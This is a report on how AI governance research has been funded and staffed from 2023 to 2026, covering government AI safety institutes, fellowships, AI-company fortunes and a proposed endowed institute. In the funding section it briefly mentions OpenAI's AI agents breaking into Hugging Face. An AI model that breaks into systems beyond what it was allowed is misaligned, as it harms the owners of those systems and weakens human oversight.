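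Within weeks Open Philanthropy invited stranded FTX grantees to apply for help. It also raised its standard for new grants in this area, partly because its assets had fallen that year, so it could not take on everything the Fund had promised. Researchers who had briefly had two large funders again relied mostly on one.

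## 2023 to 2026: government institutes, training fellowships and hiring

In the year after FTX collapsed, governments also began to pay for work on AI's dangers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States founded its own AI Safety Institute that year. Both test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks, and report the results to officials. Most of their staff are engineers and scientists, not AI governance researchers, but governments need their findings to write sensible rules. The two institutes' histories also show how fast an institute in this area can hire with plenty of money and with very little.

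### Two government institutes

The British government started its institute with £100 million (about $134 million), a little less than General Arnold's original grant to RAND would be worth today. Government backing had reached £360 million by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, says its income is £66 million a year. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

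The institute's staff grew quickly, though sources differ somewhat on its size. Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, gives an undated figure of about 30 technical staff. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, while The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees in total. Unlike RAND in 1946, the institute had to persuade people to turn down good jobs.

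Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, far more than most British civil servants. Many turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies, and some describe the work as a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who cofounded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion.

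The American centre began with a similar job and far less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. Because of this difference, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about a sixth.

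IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing. This is consistent with Transformer's report that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The ordinary pay limits are almost the same: £145,000 (about $195,000) at the British institute and $195,200 at the American centre, which is the top of the standard federal scale in Washington and the salary IFP's estimate assumes. The same salary probably attracts more people in London, where technology companies generally pay less than in San Francisco, and the American centre hires only US citizens. Still, it could have made competitive offers to many more people if it had had the posts.

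Politics also hampered the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, redirected it towards national security and foreign AI systems and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis away from safety. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, but it kept its funding and continued to publish, so the new name seems to have done little harm.

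In April 2026 the White House removed the American centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left after about three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

By the end of September it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its careers page showed that none of its six teams was hiring. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of CAISSI's senior officials. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear the White House will soften its findings.

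The centre's problem does not seem to be a lack of ability. Many people in Washington think it has some of the strongest technical staff in the government, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The centre kept testing models after the ban on publishing, so outsiders cannot fairly judge its recent work.

The British institute's work is easier to see. It has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later. The technical documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre.

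The British institute has weaknesses too. It cannot order a company to do anything, and it keeps much of its research private. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, although the institute says it has "privileged access" to their development approaches. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

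The AI Security Institute coped with the change. By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote to the prime minister in that role (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). A month earlier the government had promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biological threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

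The American centre may also get more money. IFP estimates that doing everything the administration has asked of the centre would cost $84 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

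More money would have given the centre more staff, but it would not have saved Burns's job or let the centre publish. A philanthropist could do little about either. Donors cannot easily fund the centre, though a bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which they could pay for fellowships and partnerships there. IFP was unsure the bill would pass.

### How many people work in AI governance

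*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most careful public count, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety (research on making AI systems themselves safer) and about 500 on other AI safety work. The second group is the closest available measure of the people working in AI governance. The text gives 500 people at 49 organisations, but the paper's list has 489 people at 45 organisations. The list divides them by category as follows.

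| Main activity | Organisations | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and monitoring of companies | 3 | 26 |
| Total | 45 | 489 |

The author found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. Where only part of an organisation worked on AI safety, the author guessed the share. The figures are therefore informed guesses, and some look wrong. CSET is listed with 20 people, less than half its staff in 2021. GovAI's 40 covers its whole staff, including administrators and visitors. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

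The list also omits Anthropic's policy staff, probably many Chinese groups, and academics in ordinary law or politics departments who study AI regulation. One commenter noticed that each revision of the technical count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count.

However, many of the people on the list are not AI governance researchers. It includes 79 people at advocacy groups, 85 at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and 15 at the funder Open Philanthropy. Without them, about 310 remain. Allowing for errors in both directions, probably 500 to 1,000 people do AI governance work of any kind, and perhaps half of them do research.

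The growth rate is less certain than the headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a rate of about 30% a year, but it fits a straight line to the data, which means that the field adds roughly the same number of people each year and its percentage growth is falling. It also assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which gives GovAI 40 people in 2018. In a discussion of the analysis, its author accepted that this assumption makes the early figures too high and so understates later growth.

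In 2022 the same author had counted about 100 non-technical staff. Going from 100 to 500 in three years would mean growth of 71% a year, but this is an overestimate because the earlier count missed organisations that already existed. The true rate probably lies in between. GovAI's research team grew by 55% in 2025, and the institute aimed to expand it by another 25% to 50% in 2026.

The number of people who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose faster still, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of them are new researchers, but adding the label to a profile takes a minute, so much of the rise may come from existing researchers relabelling their work.

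### The training boom

Fellowships have grown much faster than permanent posts. GovAI's director gives 74 fellows for 2025, but the training chapter of its annual report gives 81, up 125% on the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. Even if it took 81 fellows, GovAI accepted only about one application in 220.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what organisations and training programmes have published about hiring. In its discussion of technical work, it estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. It also reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. For governance and policy, it counts 15 to 20 programmes, whose graduates number in the "mid-hundreds" each year. Some people complete more than one fellowship, so the number of new entrants must be lower than these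 totals. The author had been in the field for only four months and drew heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, but sought comments from more experienced people.

In 2026, technical programmes will produce three or four fellows for every person who worked in technical AI safety in 2025, while governance programmes will produce about one for each person in their field. Technical AI safety therefore looks closer to a career bottleneck than governance does, although technical fellows can also find ordinary jobs at AI companies.

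About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields. MATS, a large and prestigious programme that trains mainly technical researchers, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. The review's author doubts that the average programme does as well. GovAI may not be typical either, because its fellowship is extremely selective and many of its fellows would probably have found good jobs without it. Neither figure shows how many people entered the field because of their fellowship.

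As a rough calculation, suppose 500 people finish governance fellowships in a year and 60% of them, or 300, want a lasting job in the field. A field of 500 people that grows by 40% a year and loses 10% of its staff has 250 vacancies, so even if fellows filled them all, 50 would have no post. In reality fellows compete with experienced applicants, but they also find jobs in legislatures, ministries and companies, which the headcount mostly excludes. Governance could probably absorb its present fellows while it keeps growing this fast. If growth fell to 10%, there would be only 100 vacancies.

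Nobody reports how much time selection takes. If each of GovAI's 18,000 applications took three hours, applicants spent 54,000 hours on them, or about 27 working years, more than the roughly 20 years of work the 81 fellows did in total. Reading each application for ten minutes would take one person another year and a half. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well, so programmes with thousands of applicants must turn away many people who would have done just as well. It suggests that programmes share their strongest rejected candidates or let them skip the first round elsewhere. That would be cheap, and would help more than another fellowship with its own application form.

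### Who is scarce

Many beginners want to work in AI governance, but good ones may be scarcer. At least a few governance programmes received many applications but did not fill all their places. The evidence does not show whether they lacked suitable applicants or their selectors were too cautious.

Supervisors are scarcer. The review cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers in technical research and concluded that they choose people who can already work alone because they have too few experienced researchers to guide newcomers. Research managers, who guide several projects at once, are especially hard to find. A good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher, so a funder might find candidates among people who edit journals or run research teams in other fields.

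GovAI's plans for 2026 would put more strain on its supervisors. It intended to host about 100 fellows that year, with its summer programmes in London and Washington running at the same time. If its cohorts were of equal size, about 67 fellows would overlap with a research team of 21 to 26. Unless GovAI brought in outside supervisors, there would be around three fellows per researcher, up from about two while a cohort was in session in 2025. It has started adding research managers and a senior editor to ease the load. Keeping its own trainees has helped too. When Luca Righetti moved to more practical work on biological security, John Halstead, a former GovAI visiting scholar, took over the team Righetti had started.

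There is much less evidence on governance than on technical research. The most thorough public survey of what governance employers want, from 2023, found that think tanks, charities and companies mainly sought researchers who could develop a useful research agenda of their own. Unpublished data that the review's author has seen suggest that employers want people who understand both AI and policy, and experienced political operators. These needs are plausible but hard to check, and the review rates its findings on governance as less certain than those on any other kind of work.

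People with government experience are probably the hardest to train quickly. Much of what they know, such as who has to approve a decision and when a proposal has a chance, comes only from doing the job. Many posts also require the right citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most are in Washington, Brussels or another capital, so a large pool of applicants can shrink to a few. GovAI partly addresses this by lending its visiting scholars to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These placements are slower than a fellowship, but they provide experience that a seminar can't. The departures from the American centre may also have made some experienced people available to hire, at least for a while.

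Managers and operations staff are also scarce. Openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's standard. GovAI responded in 2026 with a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, fundraising or running projects. In 2025 it had named eleven new operations staff, while its research team grew by six. It expects the larger operations team to let it add up to 30 more staff in the coming years. A funder who paid only for researchers would have overlooked the cost of operations staff, or left the researchers to do the administration.

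Senior operations managers tend to be either experienced but new to AI safety, or committed to it but inexperienced. Not everyone accepts that this is a shortage. One reader disputed the review's claim that almost nobody outside the community knew how to build a field, noting that environmental, labour and health movements have done so for decades. The objection seems largely right for organisers and administrators, but less convincing for grantmakers, who need to know the subject to judge which research deserves support. The review reports that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

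A shortage of founders is harder to establish. The review gives a rough guess of a few dozen new organisations a year at most, and found no solid evidence that the field has too few. But prestige goes mainly to researchers, and organisations tend to choose their leaders from among them. FHI's history shows the risk of having a gifted researcher with little interest in administration run an organisation.

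Of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's jobs page in autumn 2026, four were only invitations to express interest, including one for research director. The other four included posts for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and a leader for a new line of research. Eight listings at one institute are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the surveys and show no shortage of people just out of university.

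### Competing with AI companies' pay

The offers worth millions that British institute staff turned down were for technical researchers, and companies probably pay their policy staff much less. Even so, the pay gap is wide. GovAI spent about $7.1 million on staff in 2025, 60% of its total spending. That covered about 35 staff on average and another 20 years of work by fellows, or roughly $130,000 per person per year, including taxes and other payroll costs.

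Higher salaries are more likely to sway people whose outside offers are close to what an institute can pay, such as a former congressional aide, or a finance director choosing between a think tank and a hospital. Someone with a seven-figure offer would still face a very large sacrifice if an institute added $50,000 to a salary of $195,000, and a person willing to give up $2 million would probably come anyway. Across-the-board rises would therefore spend a lot on people whose decisions they cannot change.

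AI companies also hire people the field has trained. Some recent GovAI graduates work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. They may do useful governance work there, such as writing safety rules, so a funder need not count them as lost. But they cannot publicly criticise their employer as freely as an academic could, and few will have time to supervise the next group of fellows.

### How far the likeness to NIH postdocs goes

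As in biomedicine after the NIH doubling, funders of AI governance have found it easier to pay for training than for lasting jobs, so the number of trainees is growing faster than the number of people who could employ and supervise them.

People who fail to get into AI governance lose much less, however, than postdocs who failed to find academic posts in the 2000s. Those postdocs had often spent a decade on training, whereas a GovAI fellowship lasts three months and fellows usually have a degree in law, economics or computing that other employers also want. Most people who fail to get into the field never get a fellowship at all, and lose only some evenings to application forms.

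Biomedical laboratories also had a stronger incentive to take on trainees than GovAI does. They needed postdocs to do their experiments, so principal investigators gained from taking on more of them, whatever happened to them later. GovAI's fellows choose their own projects, and supervising them takes up researchers' time, so hosting too many would soon strain an institute. That should limit the oversupply, though less so if funders or the programmes themselves judge success by the number of people trained.

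AI governance is more exposed to a loss of funding than biomedicine was. When the NIH's budget stopped growing, the agency kept paying for most of the research it had supported. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, so if that foundation changed its mind, the field could lose existing jobs as well as new grants.

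The other risk comes from recent progress in AI, which Teichman's interviews suggest is already shifting demand from junior to senior researchers. If AI can do the literature reviews and first drafts that beginners used to learn from, institutes will have less reason to hire them, and the field will have to find another way to train future supervisors.

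## 2026: fortunes from AI companies and proposals for spending them

Much of the new money that AI governance researchers hope for is in shares of Anthropic, which began trading on 19 November 2026. The largest part is the founders' pledge of 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the latest price private investors had paid. Canelakes reports that the founders can revoke the pledge and have not settled on dates or amounts. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, although some may become available around May 2027.

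Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, and the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it can support nonprofits or pay people directly. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but has not announced a timetable for spending.

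Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. About half of its 5,300 employees take part. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion. Together, these average nearly $29 million per participant, more than twice what GovAI spent in 2025, though early employees presumably account for most of the total. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may then sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

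All these sums change with the share price. The fund, the staff pledges and the company's match were together worth about $136 billion at the offer price and $144 billion at the close on 23 November. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to a Fortune article that month on OpenAI's revenue growth. At that price the total would be nearly $200 billion, and the board would be close to being able to enlarge the fund.

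Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board.

| Source | Value | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable pledge, no recipients named |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at the offer price | Company holds the shares, no timetable for grants |
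| Anthropic staff, with the match | $66 billion at the offer price | Pledged, mostly unavailable until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI's foundation | $130 billion in October | Owns the shares; OpenAI had been planning its own listing |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $8 billion since 2014 | Directed to all its causes together |

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Berger compares this to four or five Gates Foundations. His projection covers giving to every cause. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

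### How much is for AI governance

Anthropic has made smaller cash commitments of $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Only the $200 million is close to AI governance research, and it must also pay for remedies.

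Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic describes the gift as one way to draw attention to an urgent policy debate. The gift is more than three times GovAI's yearly spending, but it funds advocacy and does not directly add to research capacity.

Coefficient Giving has supported AI governance for longer than any of these donors, but it also has other priorities. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which finds charities that help very poor people, to $1 billion, about ten times the total it gave CSET up to 2021. Stan reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood's work is mostly technical. Smaller funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund,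 also support the field.

Nobody publishes a total for current spending on AI governance research, but GovAI's accounts allow a rough estimate. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 on about 55 person-years of work, including its fellows' time, or $216,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 250 to 500 people who probably do AI governance research cost between $54 million and $108 million a year.

If Anthropic's fund and staff gave away 5% of the $136 billion each year, they would give $6.8 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least that share, though the rule does not apply to the fund. If 1% of the $6.8 billion went to AI governance research, the field would receive $68 million a year, roughly what it spends now.

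Even 1% is uncertain, because the money may go to other causes. The Associated Press reports that charities working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare hope to receive some of it, and one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children.

### Studying AI companies with their own shares

In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. It asked companies to choose evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members fall short, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and people move freely between all of them. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview and now runs an evaluator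 called Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies.

He borrows his test from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and belongs to the forum. METR asks staff to write down any conflict of interest in full, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible safeguard because it makes people set out the facts before judging them. But METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and Bak-Coleman argues that insiders guess badly.

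Bak-Coleman expects readers to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who founded Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Bak-Coleman answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. The transfer removes the couple's own gain, but unless the nonprofit sells the shares, its giving will depend on Anthropic's success.

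In a post on X, Bass (2026) makes a much stronger charge, claiming that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The figure is his own, and the couple's spokesperson has not named the nonprofit that holds the stake. If he is right about the size, the stake is worth nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, and it would be a serious conflict of interest. METR would still not be on Anthropic's payroll, because Anthropic does not decide which groups the foundation supports.

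Critics also disagree about how the money influences its recipients. Bass thinks it makes evaluators lenient towards Anthropic and also pays for exaggerated warnings that help the company win favourable rules. Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* focuses on the warnings.

Some members of the AI safety movement have attacked Anthropic, even though their shared history might have been expected to keep them quiet. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that Anthropic itself warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create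 it. These examples are less reassuring about the future, because an institute that hopes for a large grant in 2027 has a reason to be polite that it didn't have in 2020.

The problem is milder for most AI governance research than for evaluators. Evaluators may see confidential systems, so readers have to trust their results, but anyone can check the reasoning in a paper on export controls. The funder has more influence over which topics researchers avoid. An institute that Anthropic's fund pays for might find it awkward to study whether governments should stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful models, just as the human genome project's ethics programme could hardly question the project itself.

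The source of the money matters too. Anthropic wholly owns its fund, so a grant from it is company money, which GovAI said in 2021 it did not accept. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though an independent trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). A gift from an employee's donor-advised fund is harder to classify, since the employee chose it but the company may have supplied three-quarters of the shares.

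Some officials in the Trump administration, who are openly hostile to Anthropic, could also dismiss an institute's research because of its funding, without reading it.

The strongest safeguard in use is probably the one Meta adopted for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust, and trustees choose the board's members. This protects the board's income, but a donor can still decide at the start what an irrevocable gift is for, and Meta gave the board a narrow job.

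### Wallsten's institute

The fullest proposal for spending such money on AI governance research is Wallsten's plan of March 2026 for an institute modelled partly on RAND. He argues that the field lacks shared concepts comparable to deterrence or second-strike capability. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, so officials at summits misunderstand one another. Few researchers have tested whether voluntary commitments change what companies do. Methods of checking compliance with an AI treaty have only been proposed, and models of competition between AI developers rest on little data.

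The institute would employ ten senior scholars, each costing $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and four postdocs. They would choose their own questions, with no programme directors above them. Another 20 to 30 people would visit each year for three to six months, so professors could contribute without giving up tenure. Because the scholars would study incentives and institutions, they would not need access to companies' models, and the institute would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

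Wallsten wants it far from Washington and Brussels, where officials might draw the scholars into their daily business. One staff member would follow the political calendar and get papers to the right people in time, and a senior editor would help scholars write clearly enough for officials to read the research itself instead of a simplified summary. Its publications would include a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety policies constrain them, and reports on what went wrong after governance failures.

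The budget comes to $11.62 million a year.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Scholars, visitors, computing and data | $4.80 million |
| Editing, workshops and contact with officials | $1.57 million |
| Leadership, administration and outside review | $2.45 million |
| Building, travel, benefits and an $800,000 reserve | $2.80 million |

The budget comes to about $830,000 for each of the fourteen resident scholars, because it also covers twelve other staff and a building. GovAI spent almost the same total in 2025 on a larger research team and 74 fellows. Wallsten calls his institute lean, and its scholars would be more senior than GovAI's and have more time to think.

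Wallsten suggests that two or three AI companies and one or two foundations pay to start the institute. He would bar donors from sitting on the board, vetoing its decisions or reclaiming their money. He would also stagger the trustees' appointments and publish the rules on conflicts of interest. He concedes that founders have most influence at the beginning, when they choose the board and define the mandate, and his rules limit that influence much less than they limit what donors can do if the institute later displeases them.

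He gives several reasons against simply enlarging an existing body. New government institutes are politically fragile. Universities can close centres that do not fit, as Oxford did with FHI. Bodies funded by industry drift towards consensus, and he gives the example of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. Other centres rely on short grants or a single donor, and many end up working on whatever is easy to measure.

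He says the British AI Security Institute suffered a "similar fate" to the American one, but the British institute's funding has grown since it changed its name. He also describes GovAI as part of Oxford, which it left in 2021, and omits it from his inventory of institutions. GovAI already has its own board and a budget of the size he proposes, but no endowment. Giving it one would be quicker than finding fourteen scholars, a director and a building, although its offices would still be in London and Washington.

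Wallsten lists objections to his own plan. Regulation may strengthen the largest companies. Controlling AI may be impossible without controlling computing in general. Existing models, such as aviation safety rules, may be good enough, or several smaller bodies may work better than one. AI may be too diffuse a problem to need an institute. Most of these are reasons to doubt that governments should regulate AI, and an institute could usefully study them if it were free to conclude that governments should not. He adds that if he is wrong, the plan would waste about $12 million a year, whereas lacking the concepts in a crisis could cost much more.

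His argument against having several institutes is less convincing. He says that talent is too scarce to divide among them, and that nuclear strategy came mainly from RAND. But some of the central ideas, including Brodie's account of deterrence, came from outside RAND.

### Whether $250 million is enough

At a draw of 5%, an endowment of $250 million yields $12.5 million in the first year, enough to cover the $11.62 million budget. To fund a $12 million budget permanently, the endowment's annual return would have to be about 4.8 percentage points higher than the growth rate of the institute's costs. If costs rise by 3% a year, that means a return of nearly 8% after fees, which is possible but optimistic. Research costs also tend to rise faster than other prices, as they did at the NIH.

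If returns beat costs by only 4% a year, the money would run out after about 46 years, and at 3% after about 33. So $250 million would pay for the institute for a generation or more, but probably not forever, as Wallsten claims it would. A budget of $10 million a year would be much safer. The endowment also needs to sell any AI shares it receives. Otherwise, a fall in AI companies' value would cut the institute's income, and its scholars would have a financial interest in the companies they study.

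Wallsten is more cautious in his appendix than in his main text. He recommends combining several sources of income and suggests that a $50 million endowment could cover roughly a fifth of the costs. His closest model, the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, set out to raise $300 million. Forty years later it operates on $9 million to $11 million a year, and it ran deficits in 2022 and 2023. Santa Fe began with a summer workshop, and Wallsten wants his institute to start small too, with three or four scholars and $3 million to $5 million in its first year, while it seeks the endowment.

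For Anthropic's fund, $250 million would be about a third of one per cent of its shares at November's prices.

### One institute or many small grants

One argument for many small grants is that funders overlook capable people. They tend to recognise a publication record, a well-known employer or a recommendation from someone they trust. Somebody in Lagos or Jakarta who drafts useful rules for AI without a salary has none of these, and most AI governance institutes are in a few rich cities. Funders could send scouts to find such people and judge them by reading their work. Research on AI treaties in particular would benefit from people who know how governments outside Europe and North America make decisions.

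That seems right about talent, but small grants have limits. A beginner with $75,000 and no colleagues gets no supervision, which is already scarcer than money. Choosing grants also takes time. A grantmaker who carefully chose 40 grants of that size in a year would award $3 million. Awarding the $68 million in the earlier example would take 23 such grantmakers, and only 30 to 60 people in the world now make AI safety grants of any kind.

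A rapid increase in funding may also reward the wrong skills. When donors are plentiful and short of time, a researcher gains more from being known to them than from spending three years solving a hard problem, and institutes learn to describe their work in donors' favourite terms. Anthropic's staff will make this worse if they choose grants in their spare time, because they will favour names they know. If they rely on expert advisers instead, a few advisers will make most of the choices. Thousands of donors would then share one source of wealth and similar judgement, making them more like the FTX Future Fund than a diverse set of funders.

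An advantage of Wallsten's plan is that an endowment removes most of the reason to court donors, but it also removes their power to stop paying for poor work. Wallsten wants outsiders to review the institute, and says it should change or close if its research has informed no policy decision after five years. But if the money is irrevocable, only the trustees could close it.

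## How fast a funder could expand AI governance research, and on what terms

A donor who has settled the questions about independence still has to decide how many researchers to fund and how soon. Supervisors are scarcer than applicants, so the number of supervisors probably limits how fast the field can grow.

### Eight years of growth

Suppose the field has 500 researchers, the top of the range estimated earlier, and 100 of them can supervise. Each supervisor can take on two newcomers a year. Each year 10% of the field leaves, including supervisors. After four years, a third of the newcomers still in the field can supervise. Until then, enough of the existing staff learn to supervise to keep the number of supervisors at 100. Each researcher costs $216,000 a year, GovAI's average for 2025, and that cost rises only with inflation. Apart from GovAI's figure, these numbers are guesses.

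This adds supervisors to the stock model that Freeman and Van Reenen applied to biomedicine. If H(t) is the number of newcomers in year t, the numbers of researchers, N(t), and supervisors, S(t), are

N(t) = 0.9 N(t−1) + H(t)

S(t) = 0.9 S(t−1) + ⅓ × 0.9⁴ × H(t−4), from the fifth year,

and H(t) cannot exceed 2 S(t). Of 200 newcomers hired in the first year, about 131 are still in the field in the fifth, and 44 of them can supervise.

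The table compares steady growth of 9.5% a year with a surge. For the first two years of the surge, funders pay for as many newcomers as supervisors can take. They then hold funding flat after inflation, so the field only replaces people who leave. The last column shows the limit, which the field reaches if, in all eight years, funders pay for as many newcomers as supervisors can take.

| Year | Steady: hired | Steady: researchers | Surge: hired | Surge: researchers | Limit: researchers |
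|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 548 | 200 | 650 | 650 |
| 2 | 107 | 600 | 200 | 785 | 785 |
| 3 | 117 | 656 | 79 | 785 | 907 |
| 4 | 128 | 719 | 79 | 785 | 1,016 |
| 5 | 140 | 787 | 79 | 785 | 1,182 |
| 6 | 153 | 862 | 79 | 785 | 1,392 |
| 7 | 168 | 944 | 79 | 785 | 1,635 |
| 8 | 184 | 1,033 | 79 | 785 | 1,904 |

Growing the field steadily by 9.5% a year costs about $1.3 billion over eight years, the same as the surge. That total includes the $860 million needed to keep the field at its present size. Steady growth leaves a field about a third larger than the surge does, and that field costs correspondingly more each year.

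The surge provides 19% more research time in the first four years. It also leaves slightly more supervisors in year eight (166 against 151), because its newcomers arrive earlier. But by then the supervisors could take on about 330 newcomers a year, while the field is hiring only 79. Hiring falls by 61% in the third year, just as people who started training during the surge begin to look for work. If funding stayed flat in cash terms while costs rose 3% a year, the field would shrink to about 660 people by year eight.

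Supervision limits growth more than money does in this calculation. The surge adds 285 researchers for $62 million a year, slightly less than 1% of a 5% yearly payout from Anthropic's fund and staff pledges. If funders doubled the field's budget in the first year, supervised hiring could use less than a third of the increase.

The next table shows which assumption matters most. It gives the limit on the number of researchers in year eight when each assumption in turn is halved or doubled. The limit is about 1,900 in the original calculation.

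| Assumption | Original value | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers per supervisor each year | 2 | 880 | 5,020 |
| Supervisors at the start | 100 | 1,060 | 3,590 |
| Years before a newcomer can supervise | 4 | 3,540 | 1,350 |
| Share of everyone who leaves each year | 10% | 2,570 | 1,010 |
| Share of newcomers who learn to supervise | one in three | 1,550 | 2,620 |

The number of newcomers each supervisor can take matters most by a wide margin, and two a year may be too many. If newcomers need close supervision for two years, each supervisor would have nearly four at once. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort, and those fellows are not permanent staff.

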